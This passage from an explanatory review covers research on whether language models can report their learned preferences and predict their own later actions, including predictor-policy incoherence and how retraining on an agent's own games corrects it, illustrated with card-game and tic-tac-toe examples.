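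At an early checkpoint, the model's choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, even though the training never included reports.

The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose equally well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the others.

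Where a model stores its learned preferences seems to affect how well it can report them. A 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences poorly when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the preferences must be in early enough layers for the network's existing language abilities to use them.

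These experiments show that choosing and reporting can share part of their computation, as the self-simulation conjecture requires. They leave open whether the model simulates a choice in order to report on it or just reads a stored preference, much as a planner uses a learned self-model.

### Planning as if someone else will take over

A model can also misjudge its later actions without being asked about them. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, consider agents built from a model that has learned to predict other agents. The designer tells the model that the agent will succeed, and the agent takes the action the model predicts. Such an agent acts as though someone less capable will make its later choices, a problem Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence.

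Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best plan. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the later choices are, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. Half of them start with a diamond, and a quarter of those continue with two more, so 1/8 of all players win this way. Another 1/4 win after starting with a heart. The probability that a winner started with a diamond is therefore

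(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3.

The agent copies these odds, so it starts with a heart two-thirds of the time and wins only two-thirds of its games. Yet after a first diamond it would always choose two more diamonds, because every winner who started with a diamond did so. A larger model or more records of the same kind wouldn't help, since the model already predicts the random players perfectly. As with the agent that could swim but expected to sink, the error comes from using those predictions for an agent that plays better than the random players.

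Retraining the model on the agent's own games corrects this. In these games, a first diamond always leads to a win, while a first heart still wins half the time. If the agent starts with a diamond with probability p, the proportion of its wins that start with one is 2p / (1 + p). The same formula applies to Garrabrant's program that copied its odds of having gone left, given a win. Retraining makes this proportion the new p, so p rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 over four rounds. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any task that has finitely many states, actions and steps and ends in either success or failure, provided that the first model gives every action a nonzero probability in every state.

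Incoherence is measured by comparing the model's ordinary action probabilities in each state with its probabilities once it is told that the agent will succeed. The measure is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two, each of which is zero when the probabilities are the same. The total approaches zero as the number of retraining rounds grows, but it need not fall in every round. In the card game, the divergence for the first card is about 0.08 bits for the original model and after each of the first two rounds, then about 0.06 after the third and 0.04 after the fourth.

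Douglas and colleagues also trained a small network on every possible game of tic-tac-toe, conditioned it on winning, and let it play against random opponents. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games. Its measured incoherence fell after the first round and rose after the second. The experiment supports the prediction that retraining improves play, but two rounds are too few to test what happens if retraining continues indefinitely.

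Retraining also corrects a related mistake, in which the model treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose it learns from a trader who buys only when private information shows that a stock will rise. The model learns that profit follows buying, so it predicts a profit even when it buys at random without such information. Retraining on records of its own trades would correct this prediction, because its purchases often lose money.

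Developers already train language models on the models' own outputs when turning them into assistants. Douglas and colleagues expect this training to reduce both mistakes, but they leave tests on full-scale language models to later work. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds that models trained as assistants predict their next words with more certainty when writing as the assistant, and with still more certainty when reading their own earlier output. Such models therefore treat their own text differently from other text, but this doesn't show whether they also predict that their own later choices will be good.

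### How deep the tests go

The experiments by Binder and colleagues, and the repeat by Blandfort and Pawar, test one step of self-prediction, in which the model predicts an answer that doesn't depend on another self-prediction. The tests of tendencies and learned preferences don't involve nested predictions either. Language models played the two-roads game at depth 2, but the researchers built the levels into the agents. None of the tests reviewed here shows whether a trained model can predict its own self-predictions.

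A test of this could ask a model, "If someone asked you for the second letter of your answer, would you name a vowel?" The model could often get this right with one simulation, by working out that it would answer "Fuji" and seeing that "u" is a vowel. The test is informative when the model would predict the wrong letter. If it would answer "Fuji" but wrongly predict "j" as the second letter, the correct reply is no, but a model that simulates only its answer will say yes.
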